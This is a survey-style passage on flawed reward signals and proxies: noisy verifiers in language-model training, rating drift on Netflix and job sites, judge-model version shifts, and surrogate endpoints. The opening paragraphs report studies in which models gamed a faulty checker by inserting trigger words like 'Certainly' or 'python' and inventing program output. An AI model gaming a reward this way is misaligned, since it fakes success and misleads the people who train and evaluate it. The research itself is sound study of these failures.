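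The same kind of model had produced the wrong answers in the maths experiment, so they were mistakes that the model being trained was already inclined to make, not random ones. By repeating them, it earned an average reward during training 149% higher than on clean data. The correction failed because it assumes that error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, while here they depended on the question and the particular wrong answer.

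In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, deliberately adding errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual.

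Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. In one test, the checker passed any response that contained the word "Certainly". The models began their answers with it and otherwise worked through the problem as before. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly all earned the same reward, which left little to learn from. Accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the checker instead passed any response that contained "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the reward encouraged the models to write out a program and then make up its output.

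The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, as long as the model could learn to produce the word that made the checker accept them. Gupta and Joshi add that models didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. Real judges have similar weaknesses. During training with one language-model judge that approved stock openings, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

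Researchers disagree mostly because they use the word "noise" for different things. Random flips do the least damage, stored answers that match a model's own mistakes steadily lower its accuracy, and wrongful acceptance that a model can trigger at will may destroy it. Naturally occurring errors can be much milder than the "python" case. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting performance on new problems. In another, correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

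A weakness of this research is its reliance on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use one. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it has probably seen many of the problems before. The same Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Other models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a Qwen model's progress on MATH-500 is poor evidence that it can learn from a faulty verifier.

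## Does the same number mean the same thing at different times and from different sources?

Learning systems often train on ratings from several years, sites or judge models as if they had all been measured the same way. If the measurement method changed, the system may learn the difference between old and new scores instead of the difference between good and bad actions.

### Measurement invariance

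An instrument has measurement invariance if the same true quality leads to the same spread of scores at every time, in every group and from every source. In symbols:

P(score = y | true value = t, source = s) = P(score = y | true value = t)

This must hold for every score y, true value t and source s, where a source can be a year, a hospital, a group of users or a version of a judge model. The vertical bar means "given". Suppose viewers who enjoyed a film the same amount gave it four stars 60% of the time in 2003 and 80% in 2005. The rating form then lacked invariance across those years, even if its wording stayed the same.

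Invariance concerns how true quality translates into a score, but people who read a score are inferring quality from it. If a judge model always approves 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones, and half of a chatbot's replies are good in January, then 90% of the approved replies are good. If only 20% of replies are good by June, the judge approves 18 good replies and 8 bad ones out of every 100, so only 69% of the approved replies are good. Approval is then weaker evidence that a reply is good, even though the judge is still invariant.

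A change in an average score can come from the thing measured, from the instrument, or from both. Say a video app redesigns its rating form, and the average live rating rises from 3.5 to 3.8 stars. That change has two parts:

change = (new videos, old form − old videos, old form) + (new videos, new form − new videos, old form)

Each entry is an average rating. The first bracket is the change due to the videos, and the second is the change due to the form. The app's log contains ratings of the old videos on the old form (average 3.5) and the new videos on the new form (average 3.8). Nobody rated the new videos on the old form, so that average is missing. If it is 3.8, the videos improved by 0.3 and the new form had no effect. If it is 3.5, the new form caused the whole rise. If it is 3.3, the videos got worse and the new form hid the decline. The log is equally consistent with all three cases,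 however many ratings it contains.

### Netflix and MovieLens

In early 2004 the average rating on Netflix jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Yehuda Koren's 2009 paper *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* examines possible causes, using more than 100 million ratings from 1999 to 2005. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films. It might have changed the labels beside the stars, for instance from "superb movie" to "loved it", which would lower the standard for five stars. Or the many customers who first rated films in 2004 or later might have been easier to please.

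Koren ruled out the new customers by looking only at people who had already rated films before 2003. Their ratings rose sharply too. To separate the other two explanations, Koren used a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + user's tendency + film's tendency + match between user and film

In Koren's example, the overall average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than a typical film, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 less than a typical viewer. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.9, before adjusting for his taste in films. In the model, both the film's and the viewer's differences from the average can change over time.

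The match between users and films rose steadily from early 2004, which fits an improvement in Netflix's recommendations. But the baseline also jumped once at about the same time, which fits a change in how people used the stars. Koren could not say what had caused the jump. It is only suggestive evidence of a new scale, because the model's baseline absorbs anything that lifts all ratings. If faster disc delivery had made customers happier with everything they rented, the baseline would also have jumped.

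MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, did make a visible change. In 2003 it let members give half-stars, and it later replaced a drop-down menu with clickable stars. Yet GroupLens' *MovieLens Datasets* reports that the distribution of ratings stayed surprisingly consistent over 17 years. So a new form may barely matter, while a scale can shift for reasons that nobody recorded. (A steady average doesn't prove invariance either. A form that adds 0.2 stars would exactly hide a 0.2-star decline in the films.)

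Information shown beside a rating form may affect users' ratings more than the form's design does. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues found that people rated fairly consistently across different scales but shifted their ratings toward any prediction the site showed them, even a wrong one. If a recommender displays its predictions, updating them can therefore change the ratings used to train the next version.

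### Five stars on a job site

Ratings can also lose their meaning gradually. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. On one of them, a site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years, according to a 2020 version of the paper.

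Public scores might have risen because the workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other measures of the same jobs. The site had begun to also ask employers for a private score, which neither the worker nor future employers could see. Average private scores fell over the period, while public scores for the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars in public.

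As another check, the researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of early reviews and then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose too, but by much less than the real ones, which suggests that more than half of the increase was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This method probably underestimates the inflation, since written praise can become inflated too.

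Filippas and colleagues think employers inflate ratings because they don't want to harm workers. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating damages a worker's chances, so employers who would once have given four now give five. Four-star ratings then become rarer and even more damaging. A later change to the site supports this. After ten months, the site began to publish averages of the private scores, and those scores immediately started to rise, although the tone of the written reviews changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, because the scores were averaged in batches that usually prevented workers from seeing who had given which score. Concern for the workers is therefore a more likely explanation.

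Old and new ratings are therefore not interchangeable for a policy that recommends workers. A 4.6 from the first year may reflect better work than a 4.8 from the sixth, but a system trained on the raw numbers will learn that the 4.8 reflects better work.

Better wording can slow the inflation. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) reports that a randomised trial of new rating questions on a labour platform, with labels such as "the best I have ever hired", significantly reduced inflated ratings. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test of this kind. Overall, the new ratings showed no visible inflation during the test, but among clients who hired often, they may have risen by as much as a full point after 100 ratings. New clients kept the average down, so if fewer of them joined, the average would rise even if the work stayed the same.

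### Flu searches and drifting sensors

Observations have the same problem. Google Flu Trends used the number of flu-related searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

They suspected that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible. In June 2011 the company reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of sick people. The explanation is plausible, but alarming flu news can also make healthy people search, and search counts alone don't separate these causes.

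Physical sensors drift as their parts wear out or collect dirt. Suppose a power meter in a cooling plant reads 0.5% lower each month relative to the true value. After a year it reads about 6% low, so a controller trained with a reward equal to minus the recorded energy use appears to have saved 6% without saving anything. That error is large compared with the 9% and 13% savings that Luo and colleagues reported at their cooling plants. They switched between controllers daily, which gives some protection because slow drift would affect both controllers almost equally and largely cancel out of the comparison. Comparing this year's energy use with last year's would count the full drift as savings.

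Engineers can correct a drifting sensor if they have something stable to measure. A thermometer should read 0°C in melting ice, for example, so if it reads 0.4°C, they can adjust it. Satisfaction has no fixed reference like this, which makes drift in ratings harder to correct.

### Replacing a judge model

Judge models change too, because developers keep releasing new versions. If a chatbot's score changes after its operators switch judges, the reason may be that the new judge is more capable, that it has different biases, or that the software reads its verdicts differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

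Yang and colleagues compared successive models from two families on four sets of judgements. Moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy on one set from 46% to 62%. Successive MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on comparisons between two replies. But similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each is wrong on 15 of 100 comparisons, they may make the same 15 mistakes or disagree on 30 comparisons.

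Average scores can change a lot when a newer model replaces an old judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new judges on essays. Severity shifted by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, or about two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. It shifted by 125 points in the opposite direction between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite.

Developers sometimes assume that newer judges are simply stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. Each pair behaved differently:

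- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although version 3.1 had not.

The Mistral model's scores had stopped being useful, although it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. A team that tracked only the average score would have seen a moderate shift toward leniency and missed the loss of spread. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same model still distinguished good code from bad when it reviewed code, so the failure depended on the prompt and the task.

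Zhang and Yang also had each judge choose the best 30% of the proposals. Replacing the judge with a newer version changed 37% to 59% of these choices. Some of that is chance, since the same version also changes some choices when it rescores the proposals, but the new versions added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond that. Giving old and new judges the same factual notes hardly reduced the gap in their scores, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

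Zhang and Yang sort such changes into three types, which have different consequences for a system that trains on the scores.

| What changes | Consequence for training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: all scores shift, but their order stays the same | Matters if the reward depends on a fixed pass mark | Recalibrate the new scores |
| Order: some outputs overtake others | The system learns to prefer different outputs | Rescore old outputs, or keep the old judge |
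| Resolution: most outputs get the same score | The system has little left to learn from | Do not use the new judge |

GitHub's pass mark for Copilot's edits is 0.8. If a new judge scored every edit 0.1 higher, edits that the old judge rated 0.7 would earn the full reward. The same shift would do no harm in training like Cursor's, which compares each attempt's score with the group's average, because both would rise equally.

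### Users and crowdworkers

Two groups of people can also use the same labels differently. When Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the public in 2022, users could like or dislike each message. Meta then asked paid crowdworkers to judge some of the same messages. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of the dislikes.

Crowdworkers and users also gave different reasons for disliking messages. Crowdworkers marked 73% of the messages they disliked as off topic and 27% as nonsensical or incorrect. For users of the same version of the chatbot, the figures were about 47% and 40%. A team that relied on crowdworkers would therefore put more work into keeping the chatbot on topic, and less into making its messages sensible and correct, than a team that relied on users.

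Even the agreement rates depend on how the crowdworkers' judgments are combined. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and Meta counted a message as disliked if any of them disliked it. If each crowdworker independently disliked 11% of the messages that users liked, at least one of the three would dislike about 30% of those messages, but a majority would dislike only about 3%.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used a majority vote in a later analysis of BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 89.7% of liked messages as good, but they also rated 53.2% of the messages that users had called nonsensical as good. They agreed with only about half of all dislikes. The later analysis covered more conversations and focused on a larger version of the chatbot, so the counting rule is probably not the only cause of the difference in results.

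The choice of source also affects training. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on users' feedback and another on crowdworkers' labels. On test messages labelled by other crowdworkers, the first model was right 80.7% of the time and the second 88.8%. This test favours the second model, because it learned from people like those who labelled the test messages. A test based on users' own later reactions might have produced a smaller gap, or even reversed it.

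Removing users whose feedback often disagreed with the model's predictions raised the first figure to 82.0%. Some of those users were probably trying to trick the chatbot, but others may have sincerely wanted something different.

Some differences between sources are much easier to fix than the one between a crowdworker's "off topic" and a user's "nonsensical", which no conversion factor can correct. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mismatch in units. NASA's investigation board found that software from Lockheed Martin had reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had read the figures as newton-seconds. Every figure was therefore too small by a factor of 4.45, and multiplying by 4.45 would have corrected it.

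### Rescoring a fixed set

The company with the redesigned rating form can estimate how much the form itself contributed. It chooses a fixed set of videos, called an anchor set, and asks similar groups of viewers to rate them on the old form and the new one. Suppose the anchor set averages 3.4 on the old form and 3.6 on the new form, while live ratings have risen by 0.3. The remaining change is

0.3 − (3.6 − 3.4) = 0.1

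So the form accounts for 0.2 of the rise, and the videos seem to have improved by 0.1.

The calculation assumes that the form affects ratings of live videos as much as ratings of anchor videos. Suppose instead that it adds 0.4 to the ratings of weak videos and nothing to those of strong ones. If the anchor set has equal numbers of each, its average rating will rise by 0.2. But if three-quarters of live videos are weak, the form adds 0.3 to the average live rating, and the apparent improvement disappears.

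When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as a judge, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchor proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool. The anchors showed the direction of the change but understated its size.

Chance adds more uncertainty. If the company collects 400 independent ratings on each form, and single ratings typically differ from the average by 1 star, the estimated effect of 0.2 stars has a margin of error of about 0.14 stars. The videos might have improved by as much as 0.24 stars or become slightly worse. Asking the same viewers to use both forms would reduce this uncertainty, but they might repeat their first answers from memory.

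Anchor sets especially suit model judges, because a judge can score the same reply again with no memory of the first time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this into a continuous check. People label a set of stored replies once, and the current judge automatically rescores one of them at regular intervals. Changes to the chatbot can't affect stored replies, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

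Random variation also moves the gap a little, so Li treats the check as a bet that the judge has changed. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each new anchor score multiplies the stake by a factor. If the judge hasn't changed, that factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. Li places one bet on a stricter judge and one on a more lenient judge, and an alarm goes off if either stake reaches 40. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often people check the stakes. A more common method repeats a standard statistical test after every new score. In Li's experiments, that method gave false alarms in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed.

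A switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash triggered the judge alarm in all 60 runs, and Li's method never attributed the change to the chatbot. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The method can fail when the stricter scores set off the chatbot alarm long before the anchors show a change, so operators need to rescore the anchors often enough. If both alarms go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, even if the chatbot has also become worse.

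The human labels also have to stay correct. A stored reply that names the British prime minister may be right when people label it and wrong a year later. A new judge that correctly marks it down would then look faulty because it disagrees with the outdated label. Even a perfect set of anchors shows only that the scale has stayed the same, not that it measures the right thing or that a proxy will work on another site.

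### Splitting traffic and modelling the differences

Rescoring is often impossible when people rate an experience, since a passenger can't take the same taxi ride twice. A video company, for example, can instead randomly give half its users the old form and half the new one during the same weeks, while the same policy chooses videos for both groups. If ratings average 3.6 on the old form and 3.8 on the new one, the new form raises the average by about 0.2. This estimate includes the effect of any change in who chooses to answer, which a paid panel of viewers would miss.

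A random split has to begin before the company retires the old form, so the company can't use one to explain a jump in last year's log. A split also measures only what happens while the test runs. On the labour platform, frequent clients' ratings rose slowly over dozens of jobs, and a two-week test would have missed most of that rise. If the company trains a separate policy on each group's ratings, the groups will soon see different videos, and the comparison will no longer isolate the form's effect.

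Engineers can try to model a change that has already happened. Koren's baseline gave each user a rating tendency that could drift over the years and vary from day to day. Ratings from one account on the same day tended to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood or because someone else in the household was using the account.

These adjustments made Koren's baseline considerably more accurate. With fixed tendencies, its typical error on new ratings was 0.980 stars. Letting the films' tendencies change over time reduced the error only to 0.977, but letting the users' tendencies change as well reduced it to 0.961. Letting each user's scale stretch or shrink reduced it to 0.956. This was close to the 0.951 of Netflix's own recommender, even though the baseline did not account for which kinds of film each person liked.

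Engineers can separate these effects only if the sources have some raters or some rated items in common. If one site's users rate only comedies and another's rate only documentaries, a difference in the average ratings could come from the films or from the raters. Engineers also need to know roughly when an instrument changed, which could be recorded in the dated updates to the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose.

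Discarding old data can make predictions worse, even when the meaning of the numbers has changed. Koren tried giving older Netflix ratings less weight and found that predictions were best when those ratings kept their full weight. People's tastes and their use of the stars had changed, but their old ratings still helped show which films appeal to the same people.

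## When can a proxy stand in for the outcome that matters?

A measure can be accurate, complete and stable for years and still be the wrong thing to train on. Designers need to know whether an action that raises the proxy will also improve the target outcome, but they usually know only that people who score higher on the proxy tend to have better outcomes. Doctors once treated heart patients based on this kind of correlation, and some patients died as a result.

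### Irregular heartbeats

Irregular beats from the heart's lower chambers are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that a drug that reduced such beats was approved partly because of this link. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the assumption behind the treatment, that suppressing irregular beats after a heart attack would reduce sudden deaths (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*).

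Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres. According to a trial listing by the software company Veeva, doctors first gave the drugs openly to find patients who responded, and only those patients entered the randomised comparison. The proxy had therefore already improved in everyone who was randomised.

Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and continued testing a third, moricizine, until excess deaths ended that part of the trial too.

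Medical researchers call a proxy for a clinical outcome a surrogate. In what they call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A surrogate can mislead when the treatment also affects the outcome by another route. If suppressing irregular beats had saved one patient in 100, the drugs' other effects would have had to kill nearly six in 100 to produce the gap in deaths in the trial. A surrogate can also mislead when it shares a cause with the outcome. A damaged heart can cause both irregular beats and death, and a drug that suppresses the irregular beats leaves the damage in place.

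A proxy can also rise without improving the outcome when the increase comes from people who don't benefit. Suppose only unfit users benefit from a fitness app, and its reminders make 100 healthy users open it more often but drive away 20 unfit ones. Total use rises while health gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of a similar problem in online services, where a change may raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention.

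### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, explains, Prentice wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to serve also as a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and any effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome. The key requirement is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, this means

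P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received should not change our prediction of the outcome. Suppose a new recommender policy gets more viewers to watch for over an hour, and the company hopes this will bring more of them back next month. Here the policy is the treatment, watching for over an hour is the surrogate, and returning next month is the outcome.

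| | Old policy | New policy, criterion holds | New policy, criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who watch over an hour | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of these who return | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Share of other viewers who return | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All viewers who return | 60% | 64% | 55% |

In the last column, watch time rises but retention falls, perhaps because the new policy gained its extra hours by playing the next video automatically, which annoyed people. Viewers who watch for over an hour still return more often than the others, so the company's logs would still show a positive correlation between watch time and retention.

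Irregular beats cannot have met the criterion. If the risk of death had depended only on the number of irregular beats, the patients on the drugs would have died less often.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Few proxies capture every effect of an action. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that meeting the requirement also doesn't prove that the proxy causes the outcome, because the two may share causes.

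Patients with few irregular heartbeats differ between the arms of a trial. On placebo, most of them have healthy hearts. On the drug, they also include people with damaged hearts whose irregular beats the drug has suppressed, so this group will have more deaths even if the drug does nothing else. If the drug also protects the heart in some unrelated way, that benefit could exactly cancel the difference, and the criterion would appear to hold even though suppressing the beats had no value.

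### The surrogate index

A single proxy rarely captures everything, so economists combine several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records who received the treatment and their short-term outcomes, but ends before the long-term outcome is known. The second consists of historical records of both short-term and long-term outcomes, but not of who received the treatment.

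The analyst uses the historical records to predict the long-term outcome Y from the short-term outcomes S and background characteristics X:

index(s, x) = average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

The next step is to calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average minus the untreated group's. Suppose the relationships are linear and smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in past records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

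The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomisation ensures this. Surrogacy means that all the short-term outcomes together meet Prentice's key requirement. Comparability means that people with the same short-term outcomes and background have the same long-term outcomes in both sets of data.

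*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the surrogate index to price discounts, with long-term retention and revenue as the outcomes. Surrogacy requires that discounts affect those outcomes only through what the company observes early, such as how much content customers consume and what they pay at first. This assumption would fail if customers who received discounts read as much as everyone else but left when the full price returned.

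Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show why several proxies are safer than one. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who saw a shop's past adverts, 100 clicked, 40 of those stayed on the site for over a minute, and 20 of those 40 bought something. A new clickbait advert gets 300 clicks, 44 long visits and 20 sales. An index based on clicks alone predicts 60 sales. Adding long visits lowers the prediction to 22, because in the past only people who stayed bought anything.

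Researchers tested whether a short-term index could stand in for long-term outcomes, using a job-training experiment at four sites in California that had followed participants for nine years. They hid the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at the other three. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data gave an estimate close to the actual long-term effect in Riverside. For average employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate from the nine-year data, equivalent to having 2.4 times as many participants. The index can be more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

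Using early employment as a proxy for later employment was a fairly easy case, since both are the same kind of thing, measured in the same way. A thumbs-up and a user's long-term benefit are much less alike. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers don't have to assume surrogacy in each new study.

Without such past results, there is little basis for judging whether a proxy can stand in for the outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications when one data set lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant for cases where unobserved factors distort the estimate.

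*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) offers another option for companies that run many experiments. It points out that surrogacy and comparability are both forms of invariance, meaning that the link between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the treated and untreated groups, and in past and new experiments. Its method relaxes both assumptions by using each past experiment's average results instead of individual records. An analyst who uses 14 daily readings as proxies needs at least 14 finished experiments, and typically many more.

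### Four conditions for a usable proxy

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure and software package that Meta uses to decide whether a proxy is good enough. The procedure checks four conditions, using past cases where both the proxy and the real outcome are available.

| Condition | Question | Remedy if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Representative validation data | Do the labelled cases resemble the whole population? | Reweight them or label more cases |
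| Accuracy case by case | Does the proxy match the outcome for individual people or items? | Recalibrate, or replace the proxy |
| Agreement in aggregate | Do the proxy and the outcome give the same averages or treatment effects? | Prediction-powered correction |
| Stability across settings | Did the relationship hold in past experiments, periods or places? | Adjust for the usual gap and widen the margin of error |

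Reweighting has limits. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, a standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Suppose 99 of 100 labelled accounts have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100 because it represents a type that reviewers rarely see. That one account has about half of the total weight in the estimate, and the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099, or about 4.

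If a proxy's scores are too high, engineers can recalibrate it by lowering them all. But if it gives harmless accounts higher scores than scams, they need a different proxy, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores won't correct the ranking.

A proxy with large random errors on individual cases can still match the outcome on average, because those errors mostly cancel out. But even small errors can be misleading if they are larger in the treated group than in the untreated one.

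To test stability, Meta's team fits a line through the results of past experiments:

effect on the real outcome = intercept + slope × effect on the proxy

A slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 mean that the two effects are about the same size. Darmon and colleagues consider this check unreliable with fewer than five past experiments or other settings. They also acknowledge that their procedure establishes statistical agreement, not a causal mechanism. The relationship could hold in twenty ordinary advert experiments and still break in the first clickbait campaign. Training a policy on the proxy can also break it.

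### Correcting a proxy with a few real outcomes

When a proxy gives the wrong average, a small number of real outcomes can correct it. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula:

corrected estimate = proxy average for everyone + (true average in the sample − proxy average in the sample)

Suppose a classifier marks 12% of a million accounts as scams. Reviewers check a random sample of 400 and find 38 scams (9.5%), while the classifier marks 50 of the same accounts (12.5%). The corrected estimate is 12 + (9.5 − 12.5) = 9%. Using all million predictions makes the estimate less variable, and the 400 reviewer labels correct the classifier's bias. The sample must represent the whole population, or the correction will itself be biased.

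Correcting a proxy that is already good enough can make the estimate worse. The bracket in the formula is itself an estimate, and with a small sample it contains a lot of noise. Darmon and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the average squared error only if

size of the bias > σ / √n

Here n is the number of labelled cases and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between the true outcome and the proxy. If the classifier and the reviewers disagree on 16% of accounts, σ is about 0.4, so with 400 labels the threshold is 0.4 / 20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Correcting a bias of 3 points lowers the squared error from 9 to 4, but correcting a bias of 1 point raises it from 1 to 4. If the proxy has no bias, the correction only adds noise.

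Meta's team therefore skips the correction when its checks find little bias. That is sensible with plenty of labels, but a small sample may be too noisy to distinguish a 1-point bias from a 3-point one. An analyst might then prefer the corrected figure, because its margin of error at least includes the uncertainty about the bias.

### Unpaid bills and scams at Meta

Meta changed the published percentages, counts and experiment-level statistics to protect confidential information. Darmon and colleagues say the relative sizes and the conclusions are unaffected, but the following figures are not exact measurements.

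A financial risk team at Meta wanted to know how product changes affect revenue after accounting for unpaid bills. That outcome takmore than 60 days to observe, so the team built a model to predict it immediately. Darmon and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects in 22 past experiments. Some experiments tested several versions, so there were 27 comparisons.

The predictions were imprecise for individual cases but much better in aggregate. The predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects, with a slope of 0.98, and their direction was right in 23 of the 27 comparisons. A test for instability across experiments found no more variation than chance would produce, although with 27 noisy comparisons it could easily miss a moderate amount.

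The proxy did worse at predicting the size of an effect. When the team predicted each comparison from the others, the predictions were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41. Darmon and colleagues attribute this to noise in the 60-day outcome. They may be right, but some real instability could also contribute.

Meta now uses the proxy's direction to decide whether to go ahead with a change, and waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise effect size. It relies on the proxy in about 300 experiments a year. If the proxy pointed the wrong way in 4 of every 27, it would be wrong in about 44 experiments a year. Many of these would probably involve effects so small that the 60-day result could have the wrong sign too. The success rate is uncertain, since 23 out of 27 is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 96%.

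Every proxy for scams on a messaging platform failed. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts. The reviewed accounts came from a queue that overrepresented suspicious ones, and 31.9% of accounts in the queue were scams. Reweighting to match the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%.

An invented example shows how the drop can be so large. Suppose reviewers check 600 accounts of a suspicious type and 400 ordinary ones, and find 300 scams in the first group and 2 in the second. Scams then make up 30.2% of the accounts reviewed. But if suspicious accounts are only 5% of the platform, the overall rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 3%. This estimate is also sensitive to single cases, since one more scam among the 400 ordinary accounts would raise it by nearly a quarter of a percentage point. Meta's weights varied so much that its sample failed the check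 on effective sample size, and Darmon and colleagues describe the 3.0% as the best available figure, not as the true rate.

Meta tested three proxies: a larger human review operation and two classifiers based on language models. The human reviewers agreed strongly with the experts on accounts in the queue. But after reweighting, the reviewers caught only 17.3% of scams, and the classifiers caught 31.6% and 30.1%. Applying the prediction-powered correction to the human reviews without first fixing the sample lowered their estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted estimate. Meta rejected all three and began work on combining several proxies.

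Four of the six uses that Darmon and colleagues report ended with an accepted proxy. One of these, for purchases that take up to 21 days to arrive, now supports about 7,000 experiments a year. In one of the two rejected cases, which concerned advert quality, the checks stopped Meta from deploying a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. These figures show how often teams used or rejected a proxy, but they don't measure how many decisions improved.

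### How decisions shape the labels

In the scam example, selection happened when accounts entered the queue. When a system's decisions affect people's lives, a decision can also change the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses causal diagrams to separate five problems that can make a label differ from the outcome people care about.

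Bail decisions can involve all five. A court wants to know whether a defendant would commit another crime if released, but the available label is re-arrest.

- *Measurement error*: police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people.
- *Intervention effects*: the court's decision may itself change whether the defendant offends.
- *Selective labels*: nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.
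- *Selection bias*: past judges released some kinds of defendant more often than others, so the data contain too few of the rest.
- *Confounding*: a judge may have noticed something in court that affected both the decision and the risk but never entered the records.

When a decision can't affect the outcome, as when a model guesses the nutritional content of food, only measurement error arises. This matters for research because laboratory studies of how people work with AI often use such tasks, while real systems usually inform decisions that do affect the outcome.

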